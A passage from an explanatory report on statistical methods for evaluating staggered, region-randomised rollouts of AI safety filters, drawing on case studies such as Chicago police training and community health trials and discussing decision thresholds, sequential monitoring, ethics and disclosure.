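The table applies six methods to the eight rates from the earlier example, which were 18, 21, 24 and 25 with the filter and 27, 30, 33 and 36 without it. It assumes equal traffic in every region. The last column shows how often each method produced a false alarm in simulations by Hagemann, which used one-sided tests at the 5% level with three treated and three untreated clusters.

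| Method | What it assumes about the regions | Two-sided p-value | False alarms, 3 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact permutation test | Nothing beyond the lottery | 0.029 | 5.4% |
| t-test on regional rates | Bell curve, equal spread | 0.009 | Not tested |
| Cluster-robust standard errors | Many regions, or very similar ones | 0.005 | 16.1% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Similar regions, symmetric errors | 0.008 | 8.6% |
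| Ibragimov-Müller test | Bell curve, any spread | 0.032 | 2.2% |
| Canay-Romano-Shaikh test | Symmetric differences within pairs | 0.125 | Can't reject |

The t-test gets its precision by assuming that regional rates follow a bell curve. If they do, chance alone would produce a difference of 3.8 standard errors much less often than 2 times in 70. The corrected regression t-test did well with 16 communities in the HEALing simulations, but neither those simulations nor the ones by Thompson and colleagues show what happens when one region has an extreme rate.

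With cluster-robust standard errors, the analyst can fit a regression to individual conversations while allowing for correlation between those in the same region. The method adds up the model's errors within each region and estimates the uncertainty from how much these totals vary. It doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve, but it does need many regions because, as *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) explains, its justification holds only as the number of clusters grows. Even with six clusters in each group, the false-alarm rate in Hagemann's simulation was 9.5%.

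Staggered rollouts have the same difficulty. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tested the usual standard errors for Callaway and Sant'Anna's popular staggered-rollout estimator and found that they often produce far too many false positives when there are few clusters. The jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate moves, was much more reliable but could still produce too many false positives when few clusters were treated. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) summarises work by Hansen, who recommends the jackknife because his version never underestimates the variance on average. He combines it with a cut-off that gets stricter when a few clusters dominate the result.

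The wild cluster bootstrap creates many artificial data sets in which the measure has no effect. It does this by multiplying all the errors in a region by the same random number, often +1 or −1, and it re-estimates the model on each data set. With random signs, eight regions allow only 256 patterns, so this method also limits how small a p-value can be. The p-value of 0.008 in the table is 2/256. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes the method and warns that it can mislead when only a few clusters are treated.

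Flipping signs makes sense if a region is as likely to be far above its expected rate as far below it. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) proposes an alternative that controlled false alarms better in some simulations with skewed data. With more regions, the bootstrap is a useful check. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) analysed language-model output from 22 tasks, treating each task as a cluster. The bootstrap raised its main p-value ninefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which didn't affect the conclusion. The same increase would raise a p-value of 0.02 to 0.18, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

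Ibragimov and Müller's test first reduces each region to one number, such as its rate or its change since the launch. It then compares the two groups without assuming equal spreads, so it uses a stricter cut-off. With four regions per group, the cut-off is 3.18 instead of 2.45, which in the example cancels the whole advantage of assuming a bell curve.

The Canay-Romano-Shaikh test needs an estimate of the effect within each cluster. When a rollout treats whole regions, the analyst therefore has to pair each treated region with an untreated one and flip the signs of the differences. Four pairs again allow only 16 patterns of signs. The analyst can also form the pairs in 24 ways, and trying several of them will produce more false effects.

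How much this matters depends on the data. Hagemann repeated the exercise with real earnings from US states, pretending that three of six randomly chosen states had introduced a policy. The bootstrap's false-alarm rate was essentially correct, but the cluster-robust t-test still gave too many false alarms.

He also reanalysed a laboratory experiment on cooperation with 37,042 games but only three sessions under each set of conditions. With cluster-robust standard errors, four of seven comparisons had been significant at the 1% level. With his test, those four were significant at 5%, the strictest level possible when comparing three sessions with three. The weakest of the seven was no longer significant even at 10%.

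### Bayesian models

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats the regions as draws from a common population and combines the data with prior distributions, which describe what the analyst considers plausible beforehand. A simple version for region i is

yᵢ = μ + δXᵢ + uᵢ,

where y is the region's rate, X is 1 with the filter and 0 without it, and δ is the effect. The regional deviations u follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The analyst chooses priors for μ, δ and τ, and the model returns a probability distribution for δ instead of a p-value.

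In the example with eight regions, the estimated effect is −9.5 with a standard error of 2.5, which we treat as known. Suppose the developer's prior was that the effect would be about zero, with a standard deviation of 5. Combining this prior with the data gives an estimate of −7.6, with a 95% interval from −12.0 to −3.2. A more sceptical developer, whose prior had a standard deviation of 2.5, would get −4.75. Pulling the estimate towards zero counteracts the exaggeration that affects significant results from small rollouts, but the size of the adjustment depends on the prior, and with only eight regions two reasonable people can reach very different estimates.

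The prior for τ can matter even more. Eight regions give only a rough idea of how much regions vary, so years of logs add valuable information, which the permutation test uses only through the adjustment. But a prior that sets τ too low raises the false-alarm rate. If the developer uses the correct τ and no prior information about δ, and claims an effect whenever the 95% interval excludes zero, the rate is 5%. A prior for δ centred on zero, with a standard deviation twice the standard error, lowers this to 2.8%. If the developer uses no prior information about δ but fixes τ at half its true value, the rate is 33%. An error of that size is realistic, since k in the Kenyan malaria trial was almost twice the planned value. A wide prior for τ reduces the risk but makes less use of the logs.

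Hierarchical models can also give misleading intervals when they assume the wrong trend over time. In simulations by Chen and Liang where all outcomes shifted midway, the 95% intervals from a non-Bayesian hierarchical model with a straight-line trend contained the true effect only 56% of the time. A Bayesian model with the same trend and weak priors would probably have the same problem. Chen and Liang's own intervals, which rely on the random start dates, contained the true effect at least 92% of the time.

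### Relying on the lottery or on a model

The best argument for the permutation test is that people can check its assumption. Anyone who watched the draw knows that all 70 assignments were equally likely, whereas eight rates are too few to show whether regional rates follow a bell curve. This matters when the developer wants the measure to look good and an outsider has to believe the result. The lottery also leaves the analyst fewer choices to make after seeing the data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* applies this reasoning to published papers, choosing a test based on the original random assignment for 40 of 45 papers about one stock-market pilot, and the wild cluster bootstrap for 24 of 25 papers about a type of law that states had adopted at different times.

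But the exact test discards information. If rates in the four regions without the filter had been above 100 instead of around 30, the test's p-value would still have been 0.029, although the confidence interval would have shown the larger effect. With three regions against three, the test can't reject the null hypothesis at the two-sided 5% level even if the measure clearly backfires. Researchers who refuse to use a model in that case ignore evidence that most people would find convincing. They can also use models to answer questions that the sharp null hypothesis doesn't address, such as the probability that the filter removes at least a fifth of harmful outputs.

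Using a statistical model adds the most power when there are few regions, which is also when the model's assumptions are hardest to check. With 16 communities, the corrected t-test had 3 to 6 percentage points more power than the permutation test. With eight regions and an effect of two standard deviations, the ordinary t-test has 17 points more power than the permutation test.

I think the exact test should remain the main result when a real lottery took place. The developer can still calculate the test statistic with a model and get the p-value by shuffling the regions, as Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues did. The developer can also report a model-based interval, provided they chose the model before the launch and state its assumptions. If the two results disagree, readers then know which assumption is responsible.

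### Pooling several rollouts

Developers introduce safety measures all the time, so they can also get more data by combining several rollouts. A lottery that picks three of six regions to get a measure first has 20 possible outcomes. Three rollouts therefore have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 joint assignments, even if the developer uses the same six regions each time with a fresh lottery.

Suppose the three one-sided p-values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, none of them significant. Fisher's method combines p-values by multiplying them, which gives 0.0015 here, and calculating how often independent p-values would have a product that small by chance. The standard formula gives 4.3%, but it assumes that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas these come in steps of 0.05. Small rollouts therefore benefit a lot from counting the joint assignments directly. If there are no ties, only 74 of the 8,000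 joint assignments have a product that small, so the exact combined p-value is 0.009.

A combined p-value tests the hypothesis that none of the measures had any effect in any region, so one effective measure may be enough to reject it. To find out how well the measures work, the developer has to combine the estimates. Three rollouts of the same filter might show reductions of 28%, 10% and 25%, each with a standard error of 15 percentage points. None is significant alone, even by a normal approximation. Their average is 21%, with a standard error of 8.7 points and a 95% interval from 4% to 38%. If the standard errors differ, the analyst can give the more precise estimates more weight.

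The average effect is most useful when the measures are similar. Averaging the effect of a filter with that of an age check would not give a useful result. Even the same filter may work differently from one product to another, and three rollouts are too few to estimate how much its effect varies.

Chen and Liang pooled three small experiments on reading and writing, with six, five and four pupils. To put correct answers and written words on one scale, they divided each pupil's scores by that pupil's average before the teaching started. The pooled effect was an increase of 186% over that average, with a 95% interval from 106% to 266%. The interval for the writing study alone included zero. But in a test on a different scale, pooling all 15 pupils gave a p-value of 0.0002, which is weaker evidence than the 0.00006 from the best single study, probably because the other two studies added more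 noise than signal.

Their intervals also depend on the number of independent lotteries. A study that draws each pupil's start date separately has one lottery per pupil, while a study that shuffles a fixed list of dates among its pupils has only one in total. A developer that draws a single order for all its regions in each rollout would therefore have three independent results from three rollouts, however many regions took part.

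All of this fails if somebody selects the rollouts by their results. If a developer tests 20 useless measures and quietly drops the ten whose results leaned the wrong way, the other ten have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Fisher's method will typically combine them into a p-value of about 0.03. Selection also biases the estimates, because significant results from small rollouts tend to exaggerate the effect. Pooling only those results doesn't correct the exaggeration, and each added success narrows the interval around an exaggerated estimate.

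This selection can happen without dishonesty, for example when engineers stop a rollout early because the first regions look bad, or when a team writes up only what it plans to keep. The developer can prevent it by registering every rollout before the lottery, with its main outcome and grader version, and by including abandoned rollouts in the pooled result.

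## What have randomised rollouts of safety measures found?

A training course for police officers in Chicago is one of the closest parallels to a randomised rollout of an AI safeguard. The course was meant to prevent harm, a lottery set the start dates, and the outcomes were fairly rare events that somebody had to report. The published result changed considerably when other researchers checked the calculation.

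### Police training in Chicago

Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020), in *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers*, studied a police training programme that covered 8,480 officers. The course taught procedural justice, which means treating people with respect, staying neutral, explaining decisions and letting civilians give their side of events. The police department assigned training dates at random. Wood, Tyler and Papachristos estimated that the programme reduced complaints by 10.0% and the use of force by 6.4% over two years. Both results were statistically significant, and Roth and Sant'Anna say the findings influenced the policy debate about policing.

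While testing their own method on the same data, Roth and Sant'Anna found a mistake in the first analysis. It had not adjusted for the size of the groups the department trained, which varied widely from month to month.

An invented example shows how such a mistake can create a false effect. Suppose each officer receives 0.052 complaints a month, the average in Chicago before the programme. A group of 500 officers then receives 26 complaints a month and a group of 50 receives 2.6. Just after the larger group takes the course, complaints fall by 10% across the city for an unrelated reason. The larger group's total falls by 2.6 and the smaller group's by 0.26. An analyst who compares these falls will conclude that the course prevented 2.34 complaints a month, or 9% of the larger group's total, although the course did nothing. Comparing complaints per officer gives the correct answer of zero,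 because that rate fell equally in both groups. The original calculation may not have been this simple.

A lottery doesn't prevent this mistake, because it determines which officers are in each group, not how many. But a permutation test would reveal it. Every reshuffling would again put 500 officers in one group and 50 in the other, so a typical reshuffling would also show a drop of about 2.34, and the p-value would be large.

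The original team and the two economists published a joint correction, *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021). They found no statistically significant reduction in complaints and only suggestive evidence of a reduction in force. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's difference-in-differences method, which gave wide confidence intervals. Roth and Sant'Anna later analysed 5,537 officers over six years with both that method and their own more precise one. The table shows their estimates as percentages of the average before the programme, with 95% intervals in brackets. A sustained complaint is one that an investigation has upheld.

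| Outcome | Monthly rate per 100 officers before the programme | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | Roth and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 5.2 | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) |
| Sustained complaints | 0.4 | +2% (−75% to +79%) | −15% (−33% to +2%) |
| Use of force | 5.1 | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

Both intervals include the original estimate of a 10% reduction in complaints, so the course may have had that effect, but the data are no longer good evidence for it. The newer method halves the width of the interval for complaints. Without it, getting an interval that narrow would take about four times as many officers.

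For the use of force, the corrected estimate is larger than the original 6.4%, although the two analyses cover different officers and periods and average the effect differently. The evidence is also weak. Roth and Sant'Anna averaged the effect in three ways and got permutation p-values for force between 0.02 and 0.08, while a Bonferroni correction for the three outcomes would require a p-value below 0.017.

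Sustained complaints are the nearest equivalent to confirmed incidents at an AI company. Even with 5,537 officers, there were only about 22 a month in total, and with the older method the data couldn't distinguish a fall of three quarters from a rise of three quarters.

Some officers may also have trained before the date the lottery assigned them, since they could volunteer to go early, and the data contain only the dates on which officers actually trained. If the volunteers were already less likely to use force, the course would look more effective than it was. Roth and Sant'Anna checked whether officers with different training dates had differed before the training. They found no significant imbalance in their main sample, but did find one in the use of force when they included the pilot programme and special units, which had not followed the lottery. Such checks can miss smaller imbalances,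 so a developer should record both the assigned and actual dates for each region and base the main comparison on the assigned date.

The sample also includes only officers who stayed in the force for the whole period, which could bias the result if the course affected who resigned or lost their job. A developer that analyses only accounts still active at the end of a rollout would have the same problem, particularly if the safety measure suspends accounts.

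### Trials in whole communities

Chicago could randomise thousands of officers, but some programmes have to cover a whole town. The Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT), which ran around 1990, matched 22 North American communities into 11 pairs. One community from each pair was randomly chosen for a four-year programme that worked through doctors, workplaces, local media and other channels. Eleven pairs can be assigned in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value was about 0.0005.

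The programme mainly targeted heavy smokers, who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. The COMMIT Research Group reported in 1995 that about 18% of them had quit in the communities with the programme and 19% in the others. The one-sided permutation p-value was 0.68, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from about 3 percentage points fewer quitters with the programme to 2 points more. Among lighter smokers, 31% quit with the programme and 28% without it. The p-value was 0.004, meaning that about eight of the 2,048 possible assignments would have given a difference at least that large.

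The result for heavy smokers wasn't statistically significant, but it makes a gain of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. A trial with 22 units can only be this precise if paired communities have similar quit rates. The result for lighter smokers is good evidence of a small benefit, but this wasn't the trial's main question. A safety filter could likewise discourage casual misuse while determined users carry on. To measure the effect on determined users, a developer should define that group before the launch and report its result separately.

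The HEALing Communities Study, the trial aimed at reducing opioid overdose deaths, was in effect a staged rollout with two waves. Its constrained lottery still allowed more than 500 billion ways to assign the 67 communities, so the minimum attainable p-value was small enough to allow a statistically significant result. The researchers hoped for a 40% reduction in deaths, and the simulations by Tang and colleagues indicated that the trial had high power to detect a reduction of that size.

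The main results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. In the comparison year, there were about 47 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people in the communities with the programme and 52 in those still waiting for it. After adjustment, the death rate was 9% lower with the programme, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 9% higher. The trial gives strong evidence against a 40% reduction, but a 20% reduction remains plausible. The width of the interval implies that the trial had 80% power only for reductions of about 23% or more.

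The programme also started slowly. Communities chose from a list of measures such as distributing naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and expanding treatment with medication. By the start of the comparison year, they had begun fewer than four in ten of the measures they eventually introduced. The trial therefore tested what communities could start in the time available, which may have had less effect than the same measures fully in place. If a developer's regional teams need months to configure a filter, an early comparison will have the same limitation.

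### Chatbots for toxic commenters

Online platforms can often randomise individual users. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with a chatbot makes people less abusive on Reddit. They approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven communities took part. They then invited 7,393 users whose removed comments an automated classifier had also scored as highly toxic, and 893 agreed.

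After users consented, the researchers randomly assigned them either to a control group, which had no conversation, or to one of several chatbots. In the first round, the chatbots asked about the removed comment. One had no particular style, one told stories about the harm such comments do, and one appealed to the community's norms. Many users found these chatbots condescending, so the researchers recruited new users for a second round with more casual chatbots. One opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

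The team compared users' behaviour in the four weeks before and after the comment was removed. The table combines all the chatbots in each round and shows the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome in the following four weeks | Approximate rate without a chatbot | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another comment removed, first round (396 users) | 70% | −2.4 | −13.2 to +8.4 |
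| Another comment removed, second round (497 users) | 60% | +0.2 | −8.0 to +8.5 |
| Account suspended, second round | 10% | −0.8 | −6.3 to +4.6 |

Based on the intervals, the chatbots are unlikely to have reduced the share of users with another removed comment by more than about a fifth in the first round or a seventh in the second. Suspensions were much rarer, and the interval for them includes a reduction of almost two thirds. The estimated changes in the average toxicity of users' comments were small and in opposite directions in the two rounds, with intervals that include zero.

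Foote and colleagues made 27 comparisons between five chatbots and the control groups, using five outcomes in the first round and six in the second. None showed a significant difference, although one or two would normally do so by chance. They had registered the experiment in advance and published all the results, so readers can see that they didn't report only the successes.

The conversations alone would have made the bot look much more effective. Between the first and second rounds, the share of conversations showing some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share containing hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Some users thanked the bot or promised to behave better. The improvement may partly reflect who took part, since the second round's less confrontational invitation attracted 9% of those invited, compared with 20% in the first. Users who had posted more toxic comments beforehand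 were also more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the best conversations may have been with people who had posted fewer toxic comments to begin with.

A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading too, because it might have suggested that the chatbots drove people away. In the first round, users in the control group also became less active in the community where they had lost a comment, by about half a standard deviation. The removal itself may have put them off, or they may have been unusually active just before it.

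### What randomising users made possible

Foote and colleagues randomised 893 users rather than the seven communities they belonged to. Seven units would have been too few for any single split to give a two-sided p-value as low as 0.05. Each community also contained users with and without a chatbot, so lasting differences between communities hardly affected the comparison.

However, the result applies only to the 12% of invited users who agreed to take part. If the chatbots had lowered the share of them with another removed comment by 10 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the reduction among all invited users would have been only 1.2 points. Randomising the invitations would have measured this overall effect directly, but with 7,393 users the standard error would have been about 1.1 points, too large to reliably detect a 1.2-point reduction. Asking for consent first was therefore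 a good way to find out whether the conversations worked, but a platform would also need to know how many people would accept one.

Experiments on very large platforms can detect much smaller effects. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros and colleagues, 2022) reported a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. The group with prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Detecting a 6% reduction by randomising regions rather than users would take about 258 regions per group, using the Hayes and Bennett formula and assuming a between-cluster variation of 0.25 and unlimited traffic.

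The Twitter experiment also shows how interference can hide part of a benefit. Tweets that had triggered a prompt attracted fewer offensive replies, and some of the avoided replies would have come from users in the control group. The prompts may therefore have improved the control group's behaviour too, in which case the 6% would underestimate the effect of showing them to everyone.

### What AI developers publish

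No AI developer seems to have published results from a safeguard rollout randomised by region or customer group. Developers may well run such experiments, or ones that randomise individual users, without publishing them.

The results they do publish are about other questions. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues compared models that were in service at different times, so it can't isolate the effect of one safeguard. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but on simulated tasks, which can't show how people respond when a safeguard blocks them.

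Developers also announce when and where a safeguard will be available, as OpenAI did for age prediction, but OpenAI did not randomise the order of the countries. Sawarni and colleagues did randomise a safeguard in their agent experiments, but these were academic studies without real users.

A developer could publish the results of a randomised rollout without releasing any conversations. For each region and week, it would need to give the assigned start date, the actual start date, the number of graded responses and the number of harmful outputs. For eight regions over 12 weeks, that would be a table of 96 rows, and the regions could remain anonymous. If the developer also published the rules of the lottery, outsiders could repeat the permutation test and look for mistakes like the one in Chicago, which came to light because other researchers could analyse the same data.

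## How should a developer or regulator act on the result?

A rollout in eight regions will often end without a significant result. The developer still has to decide whether to keep the measure, and a regulator may have to decide whether to require it. A non-significant result doesn't show that the measure doesn't work, though many people read it that way. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

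### When a result isn't significant

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is small, that the data are too noisy to tell, or that the design could not have produced a significant result. The table shows three hypothetical rollouts of a filter. Before the launch, the developer decided that the filter would be worth having only if it removed at least 20% of harmful outputs.

| Rollout | Estimated reduction | 90% interval | Minimum detectable effect | Two-sided p-value |
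|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several hundred customers | 3% | −5% to 11% | 14% | 0.55 |
| A few regions | 12% | −21% to 45% | 56% | 0.55 |
| One pilot region among eight | 60% | Excludes nothing | None | 0.25 |

The first two rollouts have the same p-value, but the customer rollout rules out a 20% reduction in harmful outputs, so it is good evidence that the filter isn't worth having. The regional rollout is compatible with both a useless filter and one that removes 45% of harmful outputs. In the pilot, the p-value could not have been below 0.25 even if the filter had removed all harmful outputs.

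Halsey recommends comparing the interval with a smallest worthwhile effect chosen in advance. He uses a 90% interval because each end then corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%.

The minimum detectable effect can't replace the confidence interval, because it describes the design rather than the result. If the customer rollout had found a 9% reduction, the result would not have been significant (p = 0.07), but the interval would still have included reductions of up to 17%, more than the minimum detectable effect of 14%.

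A rollout across a few regions can rarely show that an effect is small. With four regions against four, k = 0.25 and unlimited traffic, the 90% interval extends about 34 percentage points either side of the estimate. The developer could then rule out a 20% reduction only if the measured rate were at least 14% higher with the filter than without it. If the developer adjusts for earlier rates, and these have a correlation of 0.9 with later rates, the interval extends only 15 points, and any estimated reduction below 5% is enough to rule out a 20% reduction.

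When a company asks to drop a safeguard because a rollout found no significant effect, the regulator should ask for a confidence interval that excludes a worthwhile benefit. Otherwise the company could get permission by running a rollout too small to detect one. Medical researchers often neglect this. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reviewed trials on bleeding around surgery and found that almost half of those testing for superiority relied on significance alone. None of those meant to show that a treatment was equivalent, or no worse, addressed its margin in the discussion or conclusion.

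### Is 5% the right threshold?

*SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, calls the 5% cut-off for statistical significance arbitrary. The cut-off does not depend on the consequences of a wrong decision.

In the earlier example with six regions, the two-sided p-value was 0.10, the smallest that design can return. A developer that insisted on 5% would therefore remove the filter whatever the data showed. Whether it should do so depends on how likely the filter is to work and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the following, all with invented numbers:

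- Offline tests gave the filter an even chance of working.
- If it works, it had a 50% chance of producing a result this clear. If it does nothing, the chance was 1 in 20, or 5%.
- Running it costs $1 million a year in computing and blocked harmless requests.
- If it works, it prevents harm worth $5 million a year.

The result is ten times as likely if the filter works, so the probability that it works rises from 50% to 10/11, or 91%.

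| Decision | Loss if the filter works (91%) | Loss if it does nothing (9%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Remove it | $5 million | $0 | $4.5 million |

The developer should keep the filter. With the burden and harm assumed here, keeping it is better whenever the probability that it works is above 20%. Even a developer that had given the filter only a 5% chance of working beforehand would now give it 34%. The filter would then probably be useless, but still worth running because the burden is small and the harm it could prevent is grave. The p-value is 0.10 whatever the developer believed beforehand, so it can't be the probability that the filter does nothing.

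Now suppose the measure is an age check that wrongly locks out many adults, at a cost of $4.8 million a year. The probability that it works would have to exceed 96%, so 91% is not enough. Even a p-value just below 0.05 could be too weak to justify a measure that burdens so many legitimate users.

A developer that keeps a filter after a result of p = 0.10 shouldn't claim to have shown that the filter works. *Beyond 'significance'* argues that results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 can't support a credible claim either way, and that only more data can resolve the question. The developer can collect those data in its next product while keeping the filter on in the current one.

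One objection is that a company can use this arithmetic to justify the decision it already prefers. If the filter annoys paying customers, the company can value the prevented harm at $1 million instead of $5 million, and the calculation will then favour removing the filter. The 5% convention is crude, but it is harder to manipulate.

The company can answer this objection by fixing the decision rule before the lottery and filing it with a regulator or a public registry. The rule could be to keep a cheap filter against grave harm unless the 90% interval excludes a 20% reduction in that harm. The company could keep the age check only if the interval excludes reductions too small to justify the burden. A regulator should have a say in how much the harm counts, since users and third parties bear most of it. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline for trial protocols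 that a developer could adapt.

The plan should also cover changes to the safety measure. For *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (2015), Prost, Binik and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was trying to make prescribing safer in Scottish general practices. The team could see each practice's data during the trial and expected to be tempted to adjust the programme if it didn't seem to be working, so they wrote down in advance what they would do in each practice at each point.

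### Checking the results every week

If a developer tests at the 5% level every week and stops at the first significant result, it gets too many false positives. When each week adds the same amount of independent information, a useless measure will look significant at least once in 14% of rollouts with five checks and 19% of those with ten. The increase is smaller if most of the noise comes from lasting differences between regions, because each check then produces nearly the same result, but waiting another week also adds little information.

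One solution is a group sequential design, in which researchers plan a few interim analyses and use a stricter threshold at each. Grayling, Wason and Mander (2017), in *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, divide up the permitted false-alarm rate with the formula

α × (share of the information collected so far)^γ.

With α = 5% and γ = 1, the analyst may use 2.5% by the time half of the information has arrived. A higher γ saves more for later, which often suits stepped-wedge trials because most of their information arrives near the end.

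Grayling and colleagues applied this to a trial of communication training for doctors in four hospitals. A single final analysis would have needed 1,400 patients. With four analyses, the average fell to about 1,040 if the training had no effect and 1,110 if it had the target effect, but some trials could need 2,080. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was 6.3% with the better of two estimation methods and 7.8% with the other, partly because there were only four hospitals. *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)*, the protocol of a stepped-wedge trial in newborns, rules out interim analyses of the main outcome. Early in such a trial, very few patients have received the new care.

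An exact test on eight regions leaves even less room for interim checks. With four regions in each group and a one-sided 5% test, at most three of the 70 possible assignments can lead to rejection. The developer could use all three by stopping halfway if its result is the most extreme of the 70, and otherwise rejecting at the end if it is among the two most extreme. Ten weekly checks would require a false-positive rate of at least 10/70, or 14%, unless the same assignments were the most extreme every time. If the regions start two at a time, the smallest possible p-value after the first wave is 0.036, so an interim threshold of 2.5% cannot be met.

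Another approach allows any number of checks. Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, describes it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1, sees each patient's outcome and bets on which group the patient was in. In Zampieri's example, deaths have so far been more common in the control group and the next patient dies. The gambler puts 52.7% of the money on "control", is right, and gains 5.4%. If the treatment does nothing, outcomes don't help the gambler guess the group, and no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

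The running total is called an e-value. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that the product of independent e-values is also a valid e-value, so a developer could multiply the e-values from separate rollouts.

This freedom reduces power. In Zampieri's simulations, the default version detected the effect in 48% to 50% of trials that were large enough for an ordinary test to detect it 80% of the time. Trials that stopped early also exaggerated the effect, typically by about half. With few regions, the gambler can make only a few bets. If a coin toss assigns each region, a bet can at most double the money, so turning $1 into $20 takes at least five regions, even if the gambler stakes everything and is right each time. If four of eight regions are chosen at random, there are 70 possible assignments, so the gambler can reach at most $70, by staking everything on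 the correct one.

Continuous monitoring works much better with thousands of randomised users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that tested for damage every hour while a new app feature went to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users. In 200 simulated rollouts using real data with an artificial change averaging 5% in one measure, the system detected the change at least 97% of the time, after about two days on average. It gave false alarms in at most 1.5% of rollouts without the change.

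The outcome was common, unlike most harmful outputs, and the system only had to detect that something had broken. Even so, Zhao and colleagues had to correct for repeated visits by the same user, which otherwise produced too many false alarms. They also warn that the lack of an alert may only mean the sample is too small, so their system released a feature to everyone only once the test had enough statistical power to detect a change of a preset size.

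Later work has extended this approach. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) gives a method for choosing the size of each stage to limit the probability that the whole release uses up a fixed budget for harm. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes how Adobe built intervals that remain valid under constant checking into its commercial testing platform. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) allows for outcomes that arrive late, as reports of serious incidents often do. Lindon and Kallus argue that when conditions keep changing, such methods are for reporting honestly what is known so far, not for declaring a winner early.

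### Making some people wait

The usual ethical requirement for a randomised trial is equipoise, which means uncertainty about whether the new treatment is better. Staged trials don't fit this requirement well. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, considered the design particularly relevant for measures that people expect to do more good than harm. Prost and colleagues object that if it is wrong to deny people an effective measure, there is no ethical argument for delaying it. For example, a user in a region that gets a safety filter in June could come to harm in April without it.

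They suggest that the uncertainty may instead be about the size of the effect, its side effects or whether it works in a particular setting. Confidence that a measure will work is also a poor guide to whether it does. Grayling and colleagues cite a review in which 31% of completed stepped-wedge trials found no significant effect on any main outcome, though some were probably too small to find one. But almost any measure leaves something uncertain, so a developer could use uncertainty to excuse any delay. A stricter test is whether the result could change the decision. If the developer would keep the filter whatever the rollout showed, its wish to measure the effect doesn't justify making anyone wait.

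If capacity really is limited, somebody has to wait, and a lottery gives every region the same chance. Prost and colleagues reply that fairness doesn't replace equipoise, because a fair draw doesn't protect people from going without an effective treatment. A lottery also ignores need. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) describes a mental health programme in India where officials and community leaders chose the first group of villages and a lottery decided the rest. A developer that chooses to start with its worst-affected region must leave that region out of the permutation test. A regulator should also check that the company couldn't have bought more computing capacity.

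Consent is difficult to obtain when a measure covers a whole region. An Australian trial in heart clinics received a waiver of individual consent because asking each patient could have biased the selection, according to *Data-driven collaborative QUality improvement in Cardiac Rehabilitation (QUICR) to increase program completion*. But that trial tested a way to get more patients to finish rehabilitation, whereas people who wait for a safety filter may come to serious harm. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is not meaningful consent to that risk. Some of the people who wait are children, and some victims never used the chatbot.

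A developer should at least obtain an independent ethics review and give public notice that a staggered rollout is under way. The notice can leave out which regions are waiting, since attackers would use that list, and the developer can publish the order afterwards. Joag and colleagues argue that all stepped-wedge trials should go through ethical review and registration, even when the organisers regard them as routine service improvement.

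Stopping rules are meant to end the wait once the result is clear. With eight regions, a rule based on statistical significance will hardly ever take effect in time, so it may reassure a review committee without protecting anyone. Grayling and colleagues add that stopping early for success may not speed up the launch if it was staggered because capacity was limited.

A developer can set rules that don't depend on a p-value. One confirmed death linked to a region still waiting for the filter could trigger a review within a day by people outside the product team, with the power to give every region the filter. The same should apply if the filter blocks crisis advice to someone who is suicidal. A single case may be chance, and acting on it can ruin the experiment, but that is usually less bad than risking more harm this serious.

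### What to disclose

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give the current guideline for reporting randomised trials. For a small rollout, the developer should disclose at least the following:

- **The lottery:** who drew it, when and how, any restrictions on the draw, and any regions left out of it.
- **The assignments:** the full list of possible assignments, or the code that generates it, and the one drawn.
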